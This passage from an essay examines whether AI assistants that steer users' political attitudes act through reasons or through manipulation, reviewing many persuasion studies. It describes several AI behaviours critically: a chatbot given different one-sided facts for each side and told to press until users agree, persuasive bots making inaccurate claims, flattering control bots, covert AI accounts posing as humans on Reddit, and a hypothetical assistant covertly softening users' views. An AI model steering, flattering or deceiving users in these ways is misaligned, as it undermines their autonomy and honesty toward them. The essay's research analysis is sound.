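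A more favourable explanation is that courtesy may have helped participants take in arguments that showed why a sensible person might disagree with them, while the blunt bot put them on the defensive. Testing this would require another bot that listened politely to people's views but gave no counterarguments. If it produced just as much warmth, the arguments weren't responsible. Some of the data already point toward the less favourable explanation. In the second experiment, participants' sense of shared warmth with the AI statistically accounted for part of the improvement in how they described opponents, but not in how warmly they felt toward them.

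The listening bot also made participants more willing to admit the limits of their knowledge, which is close to openness to reasons. They copied the bot's receptive style during the chat, but afterward showed no more of it than other groups when they answered another participant on a different topic.

### Removing the conversation

The second of two preregistered trials in Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, compared a chatbot with a page of text, which can't flatter its readers or keep pressing them until they give in.

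In his first trial, in December 2024, Walter asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine. The midpoint of the seven-point scale was to keep support at its current level, and he excluded people who already chose it. He told GPT-4o to guide one group toward the midpoint in a conversation of up to six minutes, using a list of fact-checked arguments. He told another bot to reinforce the control group's existing views.

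About 33% of the people who talked to the persuading bot moved toward the middle, compared with 9% of the control group. Most people in both groups didn't move. The persuading bot reduced the average distance from the middle by 0.39 points more than the control bot did, an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. About a month later, Walter surveyed 70% of the participants again, using a different researcher name, a new design and unrelated questions so that they wouldn't recognise the study. The effect was still statistically significant.

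Walter calls the control bot neutral, but its instructions were to make participants feel "validated in their opinions" and more confident in them. The comparison could exaggerate the persuading bot's effect, although the control group's answers barely changed. Flattery is unlikely to explain the effect, because the control bot was the one told to validate people. Participants enjoyed and trusted the persuading bot less than the control bot, but they reported learning more from it. They also said they understood people with opposing views better, though they didn't feel warmer toward them.

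The persuading bot's instructions required it to say openly that the middle position was best, so some participants may have chosen that position because they thought the researcher wanted them to. The disguised follow-up makes it less likely that this explains the whole effect, or that people had merely given in to end an argument.

The second trial, in August 2025, was about whether the United States should admit fewer immigrants each year. Some participants discussed this with GPT-4o, some discussed it with a person from the other side, and a third group read a text. The human persuaders could earn a $1 bonus for changing a participant's answer and were told not to reveal this goal. GPT-4o, the human persuaders and the readers all had the same ten arguments, five for each side.

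| What participants did | Number of people | Average move toward the middle, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with GPT-4o | 287 | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| Talked with a human persuader | 283 | 0.10 | 0.143 |
| Read the text | 277 | 0.24 | below 0.001 |

The differences between the three groups weren't statistically significant. The text did at least as well as the chatbot, even though people enjoyed the chatbot more and felt it addressed their concerns better. This is some of the best evidence that arguments can moderate people's positions without a pleasant conversation. It also suggests that the informing assistant's short note could work.

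But this trial had no control group that answered the questions without reading or discussing any arguments. Walter had again excluded people who started in the middle, and extreme answers tend to move toward the middle when people answer the same question twice. The human persuaders themselves moved 0.12 points toward the middle, about as much as the people they were trying to persuade. Reading the ten arguments may have changed the persuaders' minds, or this tendency may explain the shift in both groups.

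Walter thinks people moved toward the middle because they learned something, reinterpreted what they knew and trusted the source. In one analysis, people who reported learning 10 points more on a 100-point scale moved 0.024 points further toward the middle. In another, they moved 0.024 points less. In the first trial, people reported how much of the information they already knew, so the answers may have been scored in opposite directions in the two analyses. Until someone resolves this, the finding about learning does little to show whether the conversations work through reasons.

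Walter also found that people's attitudes changed less in chatbot conversations with more arguments, and suggests that the extra arguments put them off. But in the first trial, the bot had instructions to keep going until the participant was convinced. If the second bot worked the same way, stubborn people would have heard more arguments, which could also explain the result.

### Giving each side different facts

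The instructions for Walter's Ukraine bot show how influence can work through reasons and still be one-sided. The bot had one list of arguments to use with people who wanted less support for Ukraine and another to use with people who wanted more. It could tell the first group that the United States hadn't paid very much, since its aid came to only about 0.35% of its 2021 economic output. It could tell the second group that the United States had already provided a lot, about $175 billion.

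Walter had checked both figures, and each is a relevant reason. But the bot chose which figure to give based on which way it would move the listener. Two friends on opposite sides could both have ended up in the middle, one thinking the aid was cheap and the other that it was expensive.

This resembles Breakey's case of Anna, who keeps facts from Bob because she expects them to mislead him. Walter's participants had somewhat more warning than Bob, since the bot told them which position it favoured. But they had little reason to expect it to give someone else the opposite impression of the same budget.

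The text in the immigration trial gave everyone the arguments on both sides and moved people at least as far as the chatbot did. The topic was different, so this doesn't prove that the Ukraine bot could have worked without its separate lists. But a developer who wants to use selective arguments would need some evidence that balanced ones don't work.

### Asking people to supply the arguments

An assistant that asks people for their own reasons seems to leave them more in control. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's working paper *Beyond argumentation* tested such an assistant in two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. The AI asked people to spell out arguments for their views, a simple version of the Socratic dialogue that Koralus recommends.

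In the first experiment, Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions on restricting guns on mental health grounds more than reflective writing alone, an AI that helped people regulate their emotions, or one that corrected their grammar. The second experiment compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handguns and voter identification. After the dialogue, people with extreme positions moderated them, gave more to causes across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Only some of the effects remained after a month, and positions on issues that people hadn't discussed changed little.

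These comparisons show that using an AI can't be enough to moderate people's views, because the grammar group used one too. Writing down one's thoughts can't be enough either, at least for the gun question. According to an analysis of the transcripts, people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, though their arguments didn't improve.

This finding surprised the researcher, because theories of deliberation usually expect people to change by reasoning better. But considering another perspective can be a response to reasons. A user who wants to ban abortion, and realises while explaining why that they haven't thought about medical emergencies, has found something relevant to the question. That may give them a good reason to moderate their position, even if they can't yet argue well for the new one.

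The transcripts can't show that reasons changed people's attitudes. People may mention other perspectives because the questions invite them to, then choose a milder answer because it seems polite and consistent with what they have said. The effects were concentrated among people who were less confident at the start, had little contact with the other party and were easily swayed by cues from political elites. These people may have had the most to learn from considering the other side, but they may also have been the easiest to steer.

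In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared hearing the other side's arguments with having to make them. They recruited 527 American partisans, supposedly to provide AI training data, and revealed the study's real purpose only at the end. Participants imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance, played by GPT-5.1, at a party. Some defended their own view against the AI, while others had to argue against their own view as the AI defended it. The researchers also varied whether the AI tried to win a debate or find common ground, and whether it offered a £1 bonus. Only 58 people were in the comparison groups, which wrote essays for or against their own view without an AI.

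People who defended their own view against the AI moved further toward the other side than people who argued for the other side (by 0.20 standard deviations), and the gap between their ratings of allies and opponents narrowed more (by 0.21). Their positions also changed by 0.43 standard deviations more than those of people who wrote an essay for their own side. Their feelings may have improved more than the essay writers' did (by 0.33), but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

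These results suggest that people respond to the arguments they hear. Those who argued against their own view faced an articulate AI that kept giving them reasons to hold it. They also reported understanding the other side's perspective less well than people who argued against their own view in an essay, with no AI to answer them.

The change in feelings is harder to explain. Changes in people's positions could explain only about 15% of the extra warmth toward opponents that came from defending their own view. The rest could have come from the AI's courtesy or from losing false stereotypes about opponents. Of these two, only losing false stereotypes would be a response to reasons.

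In conversations where people defended their own view, the combative and cooperative styles worked about equally well. This seems to conflict with Hruschka and Appel's finding that manners affect feelings, but even people in the combative version received some praise, because every conversation ended with the AI commenting on the merits of the participant's arguments. An experiment that varied the praise separately could show whether flattery contributed.

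Two weeks later, 350 people came back for a second session. At the start, those who had defended their own view no longer showed the earlier improvement in feelings toward opponents, but the questions now concerned opponents on a new topic, so the improvement might have lasted for opponents on the old one. People who had argued against their own view had become slightly better at taking others' perspectives between the sessions, but the researchers hadn't planned this analysis and urge others to test the result again.

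Zhu and colleagues found another possible side effect. Compared with the essay writers, people who had defended their own view against the AI became less supportive of democratic norms (by 0.35 standard deviations). The measure may have exaggerated the effect, because 44% of answers were already at the top of the scale before the conversations and could not rise. As in the megastudy, measuring only warmth would have missed the possible harm.

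### Facts that persuade, and facts that are false

An older experiment gives stronger evidence that AI conversations can change people's beliefs by giving them reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't weakened two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the AI's claims to be true.

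Evidence can show that a conspiracy theory's claims about what happened are false, so people who gave up a false theory because of accurate evidence ended up with better beliefs. Moving to the middle on Ukraine isn't that kind of improvement, because the middle option was simply the level of support the United States was providing at the time, and no fact made that level correct. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's success is therefore much stronger support for an assistant that corrects a false claim in the immigration post than for one that moderates the user's view of the policy.

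Two large studies from December 2025 show that evidence also persuades people about politics. In *Nature*, Lin and colleagues reported experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*). The chatbots mainly used facts and evidence, and were less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. But some of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate.

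In *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues studied political persuasion by 19 language models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*). Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims in a conversation. The training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

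People in these studies may have responded sensibly to what looked like evidence. But a chatbot that gives a user a convincing, false statistic is misleading them, even though the user is reasoning from it. Showing that every user changed their mind because of arguments would therefore answer only part of the manipulation objection. A developer would also have to show that the arguments were accurate and that the assistant hadn't left out important ones.

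### Feeling free

The Socratic experiments also measured participants' sense of agency, roughly how much they felt in control. It was about the same in every condition, which *Beyond argumentation* presents as a sign that the dialogue preserved autonomy.

The finding is evidence against some kinds of influence, because people who had felt nagged or cornered would probably have reported less agency than people whose grammar the AI had corrected. But influence that people don't notice need not make them feel less free. Most participants in the feed study on X, for example, said they hadn't noticed any effect.

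Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an assistant works through reasons or through hidden manipulation. Suppose also that people's sense of agency stays the same in 90% of conversations that work through reasons and in 80% of those that rely on hidden manipulation. If it does stay the same, the probability that the assistant works through reasons rises only from 50% to

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

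The percentages are invented, but any similar pair would give a similar result. A measure that comes out almost the same under both explanations gives little evidence about which is correct.

People can also feel that their autonomy was violated when it wasn't. Someone who loses an argument to good evidence may feel that they had no choice but to agree, and may resent it. Autonomy doesn't require that changing one's mind be comfortable, though participants in Walter's study preferred the bot that told them they were right.

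Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) judge agency by what an AI system does to people. Their position paper, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argues that a system fails to preserve agency if it distorts information people need, limits their options without their knowledge or pressures them toward a particular conclusion. Researchers can check for each of these without asking people how free they felt. Walter's Ukraine bot might fail the last test, since its instructions were to keep arguing until people accepted one answer.

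### Better measures

Researchers could test whether reasons are changing people's minds by giving some participants strong arguments and others weak ones, from equally polite bots in conversations of equal length. If weak arguments worked just as well, the reasons probably weren't responsible. None of the four sets of depolarization experiments made this comparison, nor did DeliberationBench.

A month after the conversation, researchers could also ask people why they hold their present view and compare their answers with the transcript. A user can point to a reason if they say, for example, that they no longer think all the policy's supporters are liars because only one of them contradicted a report he had signed. But recall is an imperfect test, because people often forget the evidence for well-founded beliefs and are good at inventing respectable explanations for attitudes they acquired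 in other ways. Researchers could check by telling some participants that a claim in the conversation had turned out to be wrong. Participants who had relied on that claim should be more likely to reconsider their view than those the bot had merely charmed.

Another measure is whether people can state the opposing case. In an ideological Turing test, a person argues for a view they reject, and judges try to tell them apart from people who hold it. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) used this approach with student volunteers, who argued for their own or the opposing position in writing or in anonymous online debates. A user who could explain the immigration policy as well as its supporters do would show some understanding of their reasons. It shouldn't count against the user if they still think the policy is a disgrace.

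*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a trial that compares AI-guided reflection with unassisted reflection and a control group that watches a video. Participants report their own "mechanistic understanding", or how well they grasp the way something works. These reports have the same weakness as reports of agency, since people can feel that they understand a policy without being able to explain it. Asking them to describe the policy's effects step by step would be a more demanding and better test.

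Finally, researchers could test whether a new attitude survives counterarguments. For example, they could tell someone who had heard only that aid to Ukraine was a small share of the economy that it came to $175 billion. If that person returned to their old position, the conversation's effect had depended on withholding the figure. But people should sometimes change their minds when they learn something new, so perfect stability would be a bad sign too. A fairer test would compare them with people who heard both figures from the start. If the two groups ended up with different views, the order in which the bot presented the facts would have affected their views in a way the facts couldn't justify.

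## Whether knowing about the influence protects the user

A developer who worries that steering disrespects users could disclose it, which is the usual remedy for concerns about autonomy. If users of the softening assistant knew that its developer had trained it to reduce hostility between the parties, the influence would not be hidden. They might then resist it, judge whether it is acceptable, or stop using the assistant. Disclosure can help with one of these and not the others. For example, a patient who knows that a drug causes drowsiness can refuse to take it, but will still get drowsy after taking it.

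### Resisting a writing assistant

The study that most resembles the immigration post is *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two preregistered experiments, a team led by Cornell researchers asked 2,582 people to write about issues in public debate. The issues included the death penalty, standardized testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some participants wrote with an AI assistant that offered biased autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterward, their attitudes had moved toward the AI's position.

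Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that participants' attitudes still shifted when the researchers told them about the AI's bias, either before or after they wrote. It is more surprising that the earlier warning failed, because those participants could have rejected each suggestion as it appeared.

The researchers think the suggestions work because users write the biased view themselves, and psychologists have found that expressing a view can change a person's attitude. The suggestions changed attitudes more than ready-made arguments did. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), reported that most participants were unaware of what the suggestions were doing.

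Suppose the user types "The people who support this policy are", the softening assistant suggests "worried about the backlog", and the user accepts to save typing. Even with a warning, the user has written a kinder sentence than they had planned, and may come to regard it as their own opinion. The experiments concerned positions on issues rather than warmth toward opponents, so the effect on hostility could be larger or smaller.

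### Knowing who wrote an argument

Labels also failed to reduce persuasion in an experiment by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to a policy read the same message, but the researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

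Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this by only about 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief can't explain why the difference was so small.

The people who changed their minds after learning that a machine was persuading them may still have acted autonomously, because who wrote an argument often has little bearing on whether it is good. Sound evidence that importing drugs would lower their price is no weaker because a language model assembled it. Readers who judged the message on its merits would have shown the same result. Gallegos and colleagues, who had corrected factual errors in the messages, suggest that people find logical, evidence-based writing credible whatever its source. The researchers also chose policies on which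 few people had firm views, so readers had less reason to resist.

Authorship matters more when the reason to believe a claim depends on its source. In two experiments described in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the claims the images implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if someone photographed a real street. Learning that an AI made the image removes that evidence, but learning that an AI wrote an argument leaves the argument's reasons in place, so people may have responded sensibly to both kinds of label.

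Even so, the message experiment can't show that its readers were weighing the evidence, because it didn't compare strong arguments with weak ones. The label also omitted whether the author had chosen the evidence in order to persuade, which does matter to a careful reader.

### Knowing what the assistant is trying to do

Disclosing the purpose of a conversation has a much larger effect than disclosing that the other party is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two in an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Participants talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group received no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive goal.

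The chatbot moved the first group by 12.6 points out of 100 and the group with the AI label by 13.1, but it moved people who had read its instructions by only 6.3. Those people also argued back more and were more aware afterward that someone had tried to persuade them.

A vaguer warning can work too. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a conversation with a language model about housing or another political topic, some participants read that people can prompt such models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the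 model would take made no significant difference.

Warnings don't always protect users from a chatbot's influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked participants to choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's commercial influence, even when combined with a briefing.

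| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The autocomplete suggestions were biased | No reduction |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No significant change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were talking to an AI | Practically none |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's purpose and instructions | About half as much persuasion |
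| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade | About half as much persuasion |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot was promoting sponsored books | No significant reduction |

This pattern may arise because a warning helps people most when they have a claim to dispute. A participant who knows that a chatbot is arguing for more housing can question its figures, but a suggested phrase or a recommended book gives them no argument to answer. If this is right, warnings would protect users least from the softening assistant, which influences them mainly through its choice of words. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and these studies differed in many other ways.

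A warning can halve persuasion without helping people reason better. Suppose a user reads a reply containing one well-supported claim and one misleading claim, and then trusts both half as much. The warning has protected them from some of the error, but it has also weakened their trust in the well-supported claim. A better warning would make them doubt the misleading claim more than the well-supported one. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that researchers still need to find ways to make people more discerning without making them more sceptical in general. Their warning did not significantly lower participants' overall trust in generative AI, which suggests that people weren't dismissing everything a chatbot told them.

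Both sets of experiments tested a warning on a single occasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may weaken as people get used to the disclosure, and someone who opens an assistant every morning would soon stop reading it.

### What the law asks developers to disclose

European law currently concentrates on telling users that they are dealing with an AI, the disclosure that made no difference. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. In the British experiment, at least 98% of participants in every group already knew this, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label falsely remembered one. Users who open an assistant to draft a post are even less likely to mistake it for a person.

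Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding the system's purpose to the disclosure. They take the idea from EU rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to label political advertisements and name their sponsors. In their experiment this was easy, because the chatbot's purpose was written in its instructions. A developer that had trained an assistant to soften users' attitudes might have no such instructions to publish, so it would have to disclose the attitude it was aiming for.

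Users would then depend on the developer's honesty. The developer could truthfully describe the softening assistant as "designed for respectful conversation" without disclosing that the developer measures how much users' hostility falls. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### Judging the influence acceptable

Someone can approve of an influence without being able to resist it. People who choose sad films expect to cry and don't feel wronged when they do. Other people object to influences that hardly affect them. Evidence about whether users can resist steering therefore doesn't show whether they find it acceptable.

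In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) collected responses from 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a political campaign that wanted to contact them on an issue they cared about. The researchers varied whether the campaign meant to inform or persuade, and whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would make contact.

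In both countries, people rated openly persuasive outreach as a greater threat to their autonomy than informational outreach. They also found it less acceptable and less beneficial, were more inclined to avoid the campaign in future, and thought worse of the organisation behind it. They rated AI outreach worse than human outreach on the same five measures. But persuasive intent reduced willingness to take part only in the United Kingdom, and the researchers report no such reduction for AI outreach in either country, so people may dislike a practice and still take part.

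These ratings concern campaigns, and people might judge assistants differently. Voters expect a campaign to take sides, so they might resent steering more from an assistant they had asked for help. Or they might mind it less, because reducing hostility seems a worthier aim than winning votes. Participants were also judging a description of an encounter they hadn't had.

In the later British experiment, people who had just talked to a campaign's chatbot found the campaign's methods less acceptable if they knew the chatbot's purpose and instructions than if they saw only the AI label. Those who knew also supported stronger penalties against the campaign. Yet the chatbot still moved them by 6.3 points, half its effect without that disclosure. Knowing the purpose gave them grounds to condemn the influence but only partly protected them from it. The publicity test concerns whether an influence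 would survive disclosure, while these results indicate how much of its effect and acceptability to expect afterward.

A poor rating doesn't prove that an influence violates autonomy. Participants marked down persuasion by human campaigners too, although Mill and most later critics of paternalism allow people to argue openly with one another. A good rating wouldn't prove that the influence respects autonomy either, since a majority might approve of steering that a minority has good reason to resent.

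### When users approve of losing control

A thumbs-up may not mean that a user has accepted the softening assistant's influence. A developer might propose such ratings as a simpler measure of acceptability, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt them. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be "disempowering" users.

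By their definition, an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. In one of their examples, a person who cares about a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express the person's actual position, submitting it doesn't fit their values, even though they still see the facts clearly and care about the forest. The immigration post could go wrong in the same way, because a user who publishes a softened draft without noticing the change has acted on someone else's judgment of how angry to be.

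The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Some users in the study sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me".

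Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. And some users could give a high rating because they had thought about it and wanted to hand a decision over, which the researchers accept isn't always a problem. Still, their finding makes a user's approval in the moment weak evidence that an influence respects the user. A thumbs-up on the milder post could mean that the user endorses being calmer, likes being flattered or is glad to have finished the task.

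During training, developers often score an assistant's replies with a preference model, which predicts what people would prefer. The researchers found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. A developer that relied on such scores could therefore reinforce an influence that users would later reject.

### Being able to leave

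A warning that doesn't help people resist an influence can still help them avoid it. Participants' attitudes in the autocomplete experiments shifted despite the warnings, but a user at home who received the same warning could turn autocomplete off. This may be the most valuable effect of disclosure, since it works even against influences that people can't detect or argue with. The disclosure has to come before exposure, though, because turning the feature off doesn't undo earlier influence.

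Persuasion experiments are a poor test of whether people would leave the conversation, because researchers pay them to stay. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds of conversation. After that, people who knew the chatbot's purpose wrote slightly more messages than those who received no disclosure (3.4 compared with 3.0), perhaps because they were arguing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that in a real campaign, people could ignore the chatbot altogether.

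Many people do seem to ignore such outreach. By its own count, the political firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts in the 2026 campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. But people ignore campaign texts for many reasons, and in most states campaigns don't have to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

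It is harder to stop using an assistant than to ignore a text message, because a user may need the assistant for work and can't get its drafting help without the softening. For consent to be valid, the user should be able to turn off the steering and keep using the assistant.

Users also have to know what a setting does. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes an audit with 160 American ChatGPT users in five states, just before the midterm elections. Each user asked the same election questions with ChatGPT's memory on and with it off. With memory on, answers leaned toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. The results are preliminary, and the effect is small. But users could already avoid this effect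 by turning memory off, and few people would guess that a setting labelled "memory" changes the political slant of an answer.

### A small effect in everyday use

How easily users can leave matters less to the question of harm if staying hardly changes their attitudes. In November 2026, the political scientist Joshua Kalla posted results from an eight-week field experiment with 3,160 participants. Covert persuasion moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36, more than ten times as much.

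What the covert result means depends on how often the topic came up. An overt conversation is about the topic from the start, but people mostly use assistants for other things, and an assistant has few chances to change someone's view of immigration while helping with a recipe. Suppose covert persuasion worked as well as the overt conversation whenever a participant discussed the topic, and had no effect on anyone else. The share of participants who would need to have had one such conversation is

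0.034 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 9%.

Alternatively, every participant might have discussed the topic, and the covert attempts at influence might have been weak. Both explanations would produce the same small average change, but if the first is right, the attitudes of someone who asks an assistant about politics every day could shift a great deal.

Surveys make it plausible that exposure was rare. CITP Blog cites estimates that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election-related information, depending on how the question is worded. Because those figures cover any such use, fewer people would have discussed a particular policy during a particular eight weeks. The user with the immigration post differs from most participants because the topic comes up in the first message.

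In survey experiments reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a short chatbot conversation initially shifted people's responses by 0.363 scale points. Five weeks later, the effect was 0.206 points, more than half its original size, so repeated small influences might accumulate. These results are in scale points, so they can't be compared directly with Kalla's, which are in standard deviations.

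### Objections from harm and objections from respect

An objection based on harm depends on how steering affects people or politics, so a small effect weakens it, though perhaps not completely. Suppose attitudes toward a policy follow a bell curve and half the population supports the policy. Moving everyone by 0.034 standard deviations would raise support to about 51.4%, while moving everyone by 0.36 would raise it to about 64%. The smaller change would matter only in a close contest, and only if nobody else was pushing opinion the other way.

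An objection based on respect depends on how the developer treats its users. Someone who secretly opens a neighbour's letters, finds nothing of interest and reseals them has done no damage, but the neighbour can still complain. Similarly, a user of the softening assistant can object that its developer tried to change their attitudes without telling them, even if the attempt failed.

The two objections can lead to opposite rankings of the same practices. Someone worried about changes in public opinion should be more concerned about Kalla's overt conversation, because it moved people much further than the covert persuasion did. But if the worry is about respect, there is more reason to object to the covert persuasion, because its targets had no chance to answer or refuse it.

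Researchers who study covert influence face both objections themselves. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a forerunner of the autocomplete experiments, defends its methods mainly by pointing to the lack of harm. It describes the shift in participants' opinions as probably transient and no greater than the shifts advertising ordinarily causes. But the researchers also wrote to participants afterwards to explain the experiment and give them a nonpartisan overview of the topic, and 1,469 people completed this debriefing. An inconsequential shift would hardly have needed explaining if harm were all that mattered, but participants were owed an account of what the researchers had done to them.

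*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) examines a case that caused much more anger. In a field experiment they later discontinued, researchers used covert AI accounts to join discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to challenge them. Members had asked for persuasion, so the ethical backlash is hard to explain as an objection to having their minds changed. They hadn't agreed to be in an experiment or to argue with machines posing as people.

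Evidence about a developer's conduct can answer an objection from respect, even though evidence about the effects of steering can't, so defenders of steering would be wrong to complain, as they may, that no evidence could. If a developer's records showed that it had never set an attitude target, or that users had understood the target and agreed to it, much of the objection would disappear. The civic objection depends partly on effects too, since a developer that can move attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations has little power over citizens.

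A small effect also weakens the case for steering. Defenders justify steering by the tolerance it would produce or the threats it would prevent, and an assistant that barely changes its users' attitudes can't do much of either. If the softening assistant were nearly harmless because its effect was small, its developer would have deceived users for almost no benefit.
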